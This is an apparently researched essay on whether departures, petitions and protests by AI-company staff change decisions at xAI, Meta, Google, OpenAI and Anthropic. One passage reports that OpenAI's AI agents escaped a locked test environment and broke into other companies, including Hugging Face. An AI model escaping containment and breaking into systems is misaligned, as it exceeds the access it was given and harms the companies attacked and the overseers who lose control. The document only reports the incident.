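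Keeping those computers running takes skilled engineers, but not people who can design a better model than Anthropic's. An owner with this income loses less when a researcher leaves, so threatening to leave gives the researcher less leverage. Anthropic has more leverage than any researcher. Either side can cancel the agreements with 90 days' notice after initial terms that end in January and March 2027.

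### How he replaced them

Musk first turned to people he already employed. He brought in managers from SpaceX and Tesla, whom the Financial Times called "fixers", to audit xAI's staff. They dismissed several people whose work they judged inadequate. In June he put Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet business, in charge of the hundreds of specialists who help train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Garabedian had worked at SpaceX since 2021.

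Musk also had to recruit outsiders. In March he apologised publicly to "many talented people" whom xAI had turned down, and recruiters went back to rejected candidates, often offering better financial terms. The same week xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers.

Musk then bought Cursor itself through SpaceX, which announced a partnership with an option to buy in April, said in June that it would go ahead, and completed the purchase for $60 billion on or around 15 August. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November. The loss of xAI's founders accounts for at most part of the price, because SpaceX also acquired a working product and its customers, and Musk would have wanted help with coding even if everyone had stayed. Still, he told Cursor's employees that they were his way of catching up.

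The purchase gave Musk a whole team that was used to working together less than five months after the last co-founder left, which matters for any estimate of employee leverage. Few employers could replace people that way, and the nine-month wait in the earlier worked example seems rather long for an owner this rich. However, the replacements did not match what he had lost. Cursor's staff knew how to build tools for programmers, while Kroiss and Ba had led the training of new models and the research behind them. Some of Cursor's staff also left. Pearl cites a count of 45 departures between April and late August, although the company's total headcount had recently grown.

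### Weaker, or less opposed?

On one reading, exit worked as a check because it slowed the company and so weakened its owner. The stalled project, the apology to rejected applicants and the price of Cursor all fit this view. So does the decision to rent computers to rivals, which *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) described in May as a possible sign that xAI was "waving the white flag". A founder whose model trails the best ones has less power over how the technology develops, whatever his share of the votes. Anyone who mainly fears what Musk might do with the most capable AI system should probably count this as a real effect.

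The departures affect how well Musk can compete, and the effect depends on where the leavers go. Some joined Meta, where another founder has majority control. Losing people has not obviously changed what Musk wants. At the August meeting he reportedly said that AI was bound to become too advanced for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did.

The opposite reading is that the departures removed the people best placed to object. Co-founders with international reputations have less to fear from an owner than an engineer transferred from his satellite business does, so they can argue with him more easily. A former employee said of working at xAI, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." The New York Times reported that Musk warned engineers that anyone who wasted chips while the company was behind could lose their job. He required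 some of them to justify their chip use every week. No xAI names appeared on the AI employees' petition of July 2026.

This second reading also has a weakness, because nobody has shown that the co-founders restrained Musk while they were there. Ba was responsible for safety in the months when Grok was producing sexualised images of real people. In a December 2026 lawsuit, New Mexico alleged that the company had ignored warnings from its staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). If that allegation is true, speaking up had already failed before most of the founders left. Musk also had the votes and the final say throughout, so the departures could add only to his informal authority, and it is hard to know how much more of that he could gain.

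On balance, the evidence that the departures weakened Musk's position against his competitors is stronger than the evidence that they gave him more freedom inside the company. The two effects are compatible. The laboratory matters less than he intended, and he probably has somewhat fewer people there who will argue with him.

### Did he reverse any decision because people left?

The most obvious change to consider is xAI's restriction of Grok's sexualised images, including images of children, which came before Wu and Ba resigned. According to The Decoder, xAI allowed the images for weeks, then backed down under pressure from the authorities. Earlier, in the summer of 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI changed it before Babuschkin left in August.

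There is better evidence that the departures changed recruitment. Musk admitted that xAI had rejected good applicants, and the company offered some of them more money, almost certainly because he had lost so many people. But these concessions were for potential employees, and there is no sign that he relaxed the working hours that had driven out some of the previous ones.

Macrohard stopped, at least for a time, because its leader, Pohlen, left. But Pohlen is not known to have objected to the project, so the departure disrupted it rather than leading Musk to reconsider it on the merits.

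The biggest reversal was over renting out computing power. Musk was reluctant at first, but by the summer his AI unit was in talks with Microsoft as well, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. His stated reason for the change was that the company could not compete, so the departures may have contributed. But nobody had resigned to bring about the change, and the money was reason enough to make it.

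Musk is not known to have changed any decision to satisfy the people who were leaving. xAI's researchers were costly to replace and had excellent job options elsewhere, but they left over 21 months, for different reasons, and apparently without a shared demand like the one in the OpenAI letter, so Musk had little to gain by giving way to them.

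## What have departures and dissent changed at Meta's AI units?

Meta has also lost many senior AI researchers since early 2025, but unlike xAI, it earns enough from advertising to keep hiring replacements. One Meta researcher reportedly threatened to leave and got something in return for staying; no similar case is known at xAI. Yann LeCun, the most famous person to leave Meta, has explained at length what he thought the company was doing wrong.

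### From FAIR to Meta Superintelligence Labs

For about a decade, Meta did most of its long-term AI research at FAIR, originally Facebook AI Research. LeCun, who later shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded it in 2013. FAIR's researchers published their results and gave away their code, much as university researchers do. They also built the first Llama, a language model that Meta released to other researchers in February 2023. A separate product group took over the later versions.

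People left FAIR long before the recent upheaval. The original Llama paper had 14 authors. By May 2025, 11 of them had left Meta, according to Business Insider, including two who had co-founded Mistral, a French competitor. Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, left that month.

Zuckerberg had already decided that he needed a different team. After Llama 4's lukewarm reception in April 2025, he asked for advice from Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), they talked for 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first principle was that a few very good people matter more than a large staff, and its second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg recalled that Meta was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4".

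*Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* reports that in June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, hired Wang and put its AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, reports that two months later Wang divided the unit into four groups, for research, training, products and infrastructure. FAIR remained as one part of this structure. TBD ("to be determined") Lab, a small team of expensive recruits, took on the largest models. LeCun now reported to Wang, who was 28.

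Zuckerberg chose the new direction before most of the departures that made news. Earlier departures might have contributed by weakening Llama, but nobody has shown this, and Llama 3 did well in 2024 after several of Llama's original authors had left.

### Who left, and what reasons they gave

In August 2025, Business Insider counted at least eight people who had left within two months of the new unit's launch. Two researchers, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Another, Rishabh Agarwal, wrote that he wanted to take a different kind of risk, and cited Zuckerberg's advice that the biggest risk is taking no risks. Chaya Nayak, a product director who had spent nearly ten years at Meta, also went to OpenAI. None of them seems to have publicly objected to anything the company was doing.

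Meta replied that some attrition was normal for an organisation of its size, and that most of these people had worked there for years. The reply is fair on the numbers, since eight people are well under 1% of the thousands Wang oversaw. It is less convincing about Verma and Knight, whom Meta had only just recruited for its most important project.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and the product and infrastructure groups. It spared TBD Lab, which kept hiring. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, which was similar to his advice in April. The largest known loss of AI staff at Meta in 2025 was therefore management's decision, and as with the layoffs at xAI, the employees who lost their jobs had no leverage.

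LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to start a company, now called AMI Labs. He wanted to build "world models", AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves and can plan within it. In a friendly announcement, he wrote that some uses of this research overlapped with Meta's business and others did not, so an independent company suited the research better. He said that Meta would be a partner.

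He was much blunter in an interview with the Financial Times in January 2026. He said the Llama 4 team had used different versions of the model for different tests to improve its scores, and that Zuckerberg had then lost confidence in everyone involved. He called Wang inexperienced in research and objected to the idea that anyone could tell a researcher like him what to do. He also said large language models were a dead end for anyone trying to build superintelligence, and that he expected more people to leave Meta.

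The interview leaves little doubt that LeCun left because of the change of direction. The Information had reported in October that Meta was requiring an extra review of FAIR's papers before publication, and that LeCun had considered stepping down as chief scientist over it. He had also argued publicly for years while at Meta that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. Few employees could have been better placed to use voice, since he had a worldwide reputation and a good enough outside option that AMI Labs raised about $1 billion within months of his leaving. Zuckerberg let him speak but still spent the money on language models.

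Andrew Tulloch's departure in September 2026 is harder to interpret. He had worked at Meta for 11 years, left for OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. He turned down a first offer from Zuckerberg, reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion, but joined TBD Lab a few months later. According to *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, he told colleagues on 9 September that he was leaving but did not name his next employer, and Meta declined to comment.

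Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had put off leaving until the company launched Muse, its new family of models and its AI assistant. The launch was on 8 September, and he told his colleagues the next day. Waiting was considerate to them, but someone trying to put pressure on Zuckerberg would have left just before the launch, when losing a researcher does the most harm.

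Two executives have also announced departures. Emily Dalton Smith, head of product for Meta's AI for Work programme, resigned in June 2026, a few months after taking the post, according to The News International's *Meta’s top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026). Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure and co-head of engineering, said on 11 November that he would leave in early 2027, according to 财经网's *Meta基础设施主管与工程联席主管将离职* (2026). He joined in 2009 and helped to build the company's data centres, on which Zuckerberg is now spending most heavily, so he may be harder to replace than many of the researchers. But he gave at least seven weeks' notice, and there is no sign that he is leaving in protest.

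### A threat to leave that probably worked

The best evidence that exit can influence Zuckerberg is the case of Shengjia Zhao, who stayed at Meta after threatening to leave. Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, joined from OpenAI in the summer of 2025. The Financial Times reported that August that he had threatened to go back within days of arriving, and had even signed OpenAI's employment papers. Shortly after the threat, Zuckerberg named him chief scientist of the new unit. Zuckerberg wrote in the announcement, quoted in Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans* (2025), that Zhao would set the unit's "research agenda and scientific direction".

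If the report is right, Zhao met nearly every condition for a successful threat. He had a signed alternative, and Zuckerberg could hardly doubt that he meant it. Losing him in the first weeks would have embarrassed a unit whose main purpose was to attract such people. Zuckerberg also gave up very little by making him chief scientist, since he needed one anyway.

It is unclear how much Zhao gained. In the same announcement, Zuckerberg said that Zhao had been the lead scientist from the first day, so the title may only have confirmed an existing arrangement. Zhao also obtained a better position only for himself. Nobody has reported that he asked for more safety testing or a slower release, which would have been a bigger concession from Zuckerberg. The episode shows that a single researcher can bargain with a controlling founder over his own job, but it does not show whether he could also bargain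 over the company's conduct.

### What Zuckerberg did about the departures

Mark Zuckerberg has responded to departures mostly by hiring other people. In August 2026 Meta recruited Luke Metz, who had co-founded Thinking Machines with Tulloch and returned to OpenAI earlier that year. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) describes him as the latest of several leading researchers to move between rival labs. Barret Zoph, another Thinking Machines co-founder, left OpenAI for Google at about the same time.

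This circulation gives researchers good outside options, but it also makes them easier to replace, because an owner with money can usually find someone of similar ability who has just become available. Meta lost Tulloch about two weeks after gaining Metz.

Goldman's account suggests that the reorganisation of August 2025 led to departures rather than responding to the first exits, which happened in the same weeks. Observers already expected some executives to leave because of it, and Wang had warned staff by email that it would be disruptive. He said he wanted speed, and he does not seem to have mentioned keeping people.

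Meta's policy on openness has changed twice, and the second change was roughly what LeCun would have wanted. The company had let anyone download its Llama models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released, given the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). The new unit then concentrated on proprietary models that Meta could charge for (Jewish World Review, *Zuckerberg AI*). In August 2026 Meta began releasing some open models again, starting with the small Muse Glimmer, which it had trained to imitate its larger proprietary model, Muse Spark.

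LeCun is unlikely to have caused Meta's decision in favor of open models. He had campaigned for them throughout his time at the company, but he had been gone for more than seven months. Zuckerberg said that open models spread the benefits of AI and help American developers compete with Chinese ones. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta might also be trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Either motive would have been enough without pressure from staff.

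LeCun's departure made no publicly visible difference to what Meta builds. The company kept training large language models, and in October 2026 it introduced Muse Wonder, the new unit's first model that Meta describes as frontier-class. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index in November, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but had not scored the stronger Muse Wonder Full.

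Meta differs from xAI mainly in its finances. xAI was making heavy losses when its co-founders left, whereas Meta's revenue, nearly all from advertising, had reached $46.6 billion a quarter by the summer of 2025. Witman puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $130 billion to $145 billion. A hundred researchers at $20 million a year each would add $2 billion, or about 1.5%, to that budget. Meta needs outside investors to pay for its data centres, but it can afford to replace almost any researcher who leaves if a suitable person is willing to come.

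### Zhao signs, Zuckerberg disagrees

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. Zhao signed it as Meta's chief scientist. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor, also signed. Meta had made Song vice-president of AI research in June (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*).

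Zhao added a personal warning, although his job was to help Meta build AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. He thought the leading labs were very close to such AI. "AI is progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for," he wrote, and he predicted "unprecedented social and safety risks".

Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also signed, whereas Zhao was taking a position that Meta soon argued against. He was not asking Meta to act alone, however. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but were worried about how the technology was advancing, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

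Zuckerberg published an essay on 10 August, about two weeks after the petition. He promoted it with a column in The Wall Street Journal and interviews with three newspapers, and complained that rival labs' talk was full of doom. Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026) reported that he thought the biggest risk was one company or institution having too much control over superintelligence. His remedy was to distribute the technology widely. He was talking about power in society, not company votes, but the argument is awkward for him because Meta's other shareholders cannot outvote him.

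The two men disagreed, though they were partly discussing different things. Zhao wanted governments to have the means to slow AI development. Someone who fears concentrated control has reason to distrust such means, because whoever operates them would have great power over everyone else's research. Releasing a model's weights also makes later restraint harder, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This hardly matters for Muse Glimmer, which is small, but it would matter more for a more capable model.

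Critics of Zuckerberg's essay wanted to go further than Zhao. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that governments urgently needed to "facilitate a pause on advanced AI development". Zuckerberg does not seem to have answered Zhao by name, and it is unclear whether he wrote the essay with the petition in mind. He had published a similar essay about "personal superintelligence" a year earlier, so he probably did not need a petition to prompt him.

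### What happened to the people who signed

Nothing public suggests that Meta punished Zhao or Yue for signing, or that either of them gained influence by it. Zuckerberg had good reason not to dismiss Zhao. Firing a chief scientist for asking the government to prepare for emergencies would have been widely reported, and several competitors would soon have hired him. Being able to find another job easily may give a senior researcher who speaks out some modest protection, even if it does not make the owner listen.

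It is not clear whether Meta dismissed Song personally. She had come to Meta in June with other staff of Virtue AI, a safety start-up she had co-founded. On 2 October Meta said it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed clashing work styles and said the company was still focused on AI safety. 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, names Song among those who joined from Virtue.

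The dismissals came about nine weeks after the petition, but no evidence supports the idea that they were retaliation. Yue, who also works on safety and signed the petition, is not known to have lost her job. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Meta has fewer safety specialists than it had in the summer, and those who remain have seen how quickly it can reverse a decision to employ them.

### Did the staff influence the White House accord?

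On 29 September Zuckerberg signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety at the White House with President Trump, Amodei, Musk, and leaders of Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to consider the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it.

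The pledge was at least a public commitment on safety by Meta, made two months after its chief scientist, Zhao, signed a petition asking for government action. If his signature had contributed to the pledge, that would be an important success for voice at a founder-controlled company. The available accounts suggest that the pledge came from Zuckerberg himself. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had and reports that he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the dinner was for China's president, Xi Jinping, and that Zuckerberg pitched the accord there and then drafted it. No report seems to credit Zhao, the petition or anyone else on Meta's staff.

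Meta attended a White House meeting on 4 August about a voluntary scheme for vetting new models (Fortune, 2026). In early September Zuckerberg reportedly telephoned Trump about a proposed AI regulator, and both designs then under consideration would have left industry in charge (Constantin, 2026). Zuckerberg has argued that developers should set their own pace without outside regulation (전).

The accord fits that view much better than the petition. None of the reported commitments would slow research or give a government the means to do so, and Trump promised the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology. Some of the companies were already doing part of what they had promised. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

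The petition may have had a weaker, indirect effect. It was one of several pressures on the industry that summer, along with public anxiety about AI and the disclosure that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Zuckerberg might plausibly have offered a mild agreement to head off a stricter one. If so, the signatories added to the pressure he was responding to, but their dissent led him to a policy designed to avoid what they had asked for.

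The board committee is the part of the accord that bears most directly on Zuckerberg's control. Meta's directors will receive reports from auditors who are not his employees, so they may learn things he would rather keep from them. But he chooses the directors, so a safety committee might at best win concessions from him, as the committee that reviewed his Class C plan did.

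## When has staff dissent changed a company's decision?

The researchers who left xAI and Meta seem to have changed little there except who held which job. Employees at Google and OpenAI have had more influence. Google gave up a military contract after its staff protested, and OpenAI's president withheld $25 million that a political group was expecting from him. But a similar protest by Google's staff failed in 2026, and by then the company had withdrawn a promise they had won with the first protest.

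### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. They wanted Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy against ever building technology for war. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* recounts that Google let the contract expire and published a set of AI Principles. The company promised not to develop technology designed to cause harm, or surveillance that violated international norms.

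The protest changed what Google did, but it did not stop the military from analysing drone footage with AI. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the data-analysis company Palantir took over the contract, and the military later used Anthropic's models in classified settings through Maven.

Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. In early 2025 the company removed the section that ruled out applications "likely to cause harm". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, denied that he had compromised to keep pursuing human-level AI. He cited geopolitical uncertainty and said that democratic values might not win without help. Google had also become less tolerant of protesters. In 2024 it fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

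When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, Google agreed to clauses that barred military use of DeepMind's technology and put any human-level AI under an independent ethics board. The board met once, in 2015. In 2017 the founders tried to break away, but they stayed after Google raised their pay and their staff's. A contract is a stronger promise than a published principle, but these clauses were no more effective, probably because the people entitled to complain about a breach now worked for Google.

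### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept military contract terms that lacked guarantees against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic refused to sign without those guarantees, and the Trump administration labelled it a supply chain risk, a label it had otherwise given only to companies tied to American adversaries. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time.

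In late February, employees of those two companies published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to stand together and refuse the Pentagon permission for the same two uses. They thought the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." A public list of names was meant to show where employees stood, much as the OpenAI staff's list had in November 2023.

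The list of signatures grew quickly. The Decoder counted nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* put the total above 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Lovely later counted nearly 1,000 from Google and more than 100 from OpenAI. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. Later, over 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work altogether.

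None of this stopped the contracts. Google agreed to a classified deal in April, and on 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI and SpaceX also signed. The agreements allow "any lawful use", which may include much of what the protesting staff feared. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told staff in a memo that the government can legally buy private data about Americans and use AI to profile them.

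Alex Turner tried to stop the deal while he worked at DeepMind. In his own time, he wrote a set of limits and oversight rules for government contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. He had lunch with Dean, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and sent a direct message to the CEO. Turner says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, that nobody evaluated his proposal, and that the company then quietly signed. This account comes only from Turner, who lost the dispute, but if it is accurate, having a sympathetic chief scientist was not enough to stop the deal.

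Refusing the Pentagon probably looked much riskier to Google in 2026 than in 2018. Google had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and competitors were willing to accept the terms. The signatories also did not threaten to resign if Google went ahead, so managers had little reason to expect many to leave.

Some people left afterwards. A Google director quit in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Turner published his reasons for leaving in July. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Liguori had stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday.

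These resignations came too late to affect the signing, although they might make Google more cautious about the next contract. A DeepMind employee who spoke anonymously to the BBC was doubtful, saying that many committed people could leave but others at the start of their careers could replace them in "a changing of the guard". Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces the BBC's report, along with Google's reply that it reviews such contracts consistently and follows its AI principles.

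### DeepMind's staff vote for a union

In May 2026, within days of the Pentagon's announcement, DeepMind's British employees voted to unionise for reasons other than pay. Lovely describes the vote as a first for a leading AI company. One worker told The Guardian that reports of the coming Pentagon deal had been a particular motive, and another mentioned Israel's war in Gaza.

The staff had three demands:

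- Google should rule out building anything meant mainly to hurt people.
- It should set up an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Each employee should have the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

The first demand would restore much of the pledge that Google dropped in 2025. The third might matter more in practice, because at present an engineer who refuses a task depends on a manager's goodwill, and a formal right to refuse would make that much less risky.

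If Google said no, the organisers were considering protests and "research strikes". Participants would avoid work likely to improve important products such as Gemini, Google's AI model, but would keep making minor updates so that managers did not notice. Secrecy would protect them from dismissal but weaken their bargaining position, because a manager who did not know about the strike would have no reason to make concessions to end it. He might attribute slow progress on Gemini to a hard technical problem, or punish the wrong people for it.

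Google does not seem to have granted any of the three demands, and people were still resigning over the military contracts in October. A vote to join a union does not by itself oblige a British employer to negotiate. But the organisers have given DeepMind's staff a body that still exists after the news coverage ends, which signatories of an open letter lack.

### Who signed *Pacing the Frontier*?

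The petition *Pacing the Frontier* gathered more signatures than the Pentagon letter, but it is harder to call dissent because its signatories made their request to the American government, not to their employers.

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, and a copy archived that day lists 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter of them anonymous. Mowshowitz's blog post on the petition, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a calculation from that evening that divides each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

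| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share of LinkedIn headcount that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not calculated |
| Other companies | 18 | Not calculated |
| xAI or SpaceX | 0 | 0% |

The total reached 1,171 the next day and 1,224 soon after, when Mowshowitz noted that xAI was still "conspicuously missing". By September it had passed 1,300. OpenAI's share grew noticeably. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, puts the number of OpenAI signatories at 394 in October.

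The percentages are rough. LinkedIn showed 10,473 people at OpenAI, more than twice the 4,500 or so it is said to employ. If the smaller figure is right, nearly 8% of OpenAI's staff had signed by that evening, not far below Anthropic's share. Google's signatories included people in its cloud and hardware businesses, so fewer than 1.9% of DeepMind's researchers may have signed. Meta is very large, and some of its 62 signatories worked on virtual reality or ordinary software.

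Even with these problems, xAI's size probably doesn't explain why nobody there signed. If it had 500 AI engineers and they had signed at Google's rate, the list would have included about ten of them. We can't tell from the list why it included none. xAI's staff may have feared Musk, disagreed with the petition, or not known the organisers, who presumably collected many signatures through friends. People could sign anonymously, so fear of publicity is at most part of the explanation.

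Signing was also much easier at some companies than at others. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text. Amodei signed it himself, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Signing took more courage at Meta, given Zuckerberg's views, so the 62 signatures from Meta may be better evidence of independence than the 533 from Anthropic.

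The petition's mild wording helped it attract signatures but also drew most of the criticism. Mowshowitz thought it went about as far as it could without losing important names. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks AI could well destroy civilisation, complained that it was "softpedaling". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." That criticism is fair to Amodei, who runs Anthropic, but less fair to an engineer at Google, who doesn't control the company.

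The petition does not appear to have changed any company decision. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but Altman said a security breach had forced it to. During a test, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a locked environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, a week before the petition. On 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

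John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a more modest reason for signing. He thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. It probably did. A researcher at Google who wants her managers to prepare for a slowdown now knows that nearly 200 colleagues agree, and the managers know it too.

### Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

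Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He, Liguori and Kirsch were among the signatories in July. On 7 September he announced his resignation online, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff did understand, he wrote, but were "locked in a race" because they trusted no competitor to be as responsible.

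Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this while staying at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell its shares to the public. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

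This is close to what Hirschman saw in East Germany, where people leaving prompted others to speak. It may also reflect well on Anthropic, since employees who expected punishment would have been less likely to write this under their own names. But Coxon had already left and named no conditions for returning, and Hubinger and Marks did not threaten to follow him. Nobody has linked a particular decision at Anthropic to the episode. Its main effect was probably to show outsiders how worried some of the company's safety researchers were.

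### Greg Brockman's $25 million

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI. The group announced that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They paid the first half. In February 2026 the group said the rest would arrive by the end of March, but it didn't.

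Some OpenAI employees saw the donations as an attempt by their leaders to block regulation. On 1 June the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which says that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and reminds readers that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for staff that day.

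Ten days later Brockman wrote to employees on the company's internal Slack. He said he felt "terrible" that the group had become such a distraction for people at OpenAI, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". Outsiders learned of the message only when The New York Times reported it on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

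The decision had held for nearly four months by then, though "at this time" leaves Brockman free to change his mind. Leading the Future could also manage without him, since the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had given it $50 million. Some OpenAI employees wanted to go further and said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival group, the Guardrails Alliance. That was less than 1% of what Brockman had withheld. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI staff's political donations had aligned them with Anthropic, their competitor.

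OpenAI also changed its position on regulation. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the company backed an Illinois bill that required AI developers to disclose more and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI away from resisting such laws.

### Was it really the staff?

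Executives had reasons besides staff dissent to change course in 2026. AI had become politically unpopular, OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies, and many people in the industry thought some regulation was inevitable. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to this and were trying to make the rules as favourable as possible.

These pressures explain OpenAI's support for the state bills fairly well. If a bill is likely to pass anyway, a company loses little by backing it and may gain some influence over how officials apply it. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's policy to what it was seeing in its own technology, but the spokesperson had reason to play down the staff's influence, just as the employees had reason to exaggerate it. An OpenAI investor supported the employees' account, telling Curi that AI chief executives must embrace regulation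 to keep their best researchers. Staff pressure probably made OpenAI move sooner, but it is hard to say that the company would have kept resisting without it.

The case for staff influence on Brockman is stronger. He wrote his message in June, before OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, so they cannot have prompted it. The QuitGPT consumer boycott is a more serious rival explanation. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that the organisers claimed 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, partly because Brockman had also given $25 million to a group supporting President Trump. Nobody seems to have checked that number. Brockman had already missed the expected payment date, so he may have had doubts before the argument in June. But if he had mainly wanted to satisfy angry customers, he would presumably have told them. He told only the staff, and he cited the effect on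 them as his reason.

Google's decision to leave Project Maven in 2018 remains the clearest case. The Pentagon wanted Google to continue, and Google had a commercial interest in military work. The project also drew public criticism, but employees started the protest and supplied most of its force. It is hard to see why Google would have left had they not protested.

### Who elected the researchers?

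Curi describes a "small cadre" of researchers with extraordinary influence over OpenAI and its competitors. The most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The public did not elect them and cannot remove them. If they can stop a company from working with an elected government, a few hundred rich specialists are deciding questions that voters should decide.

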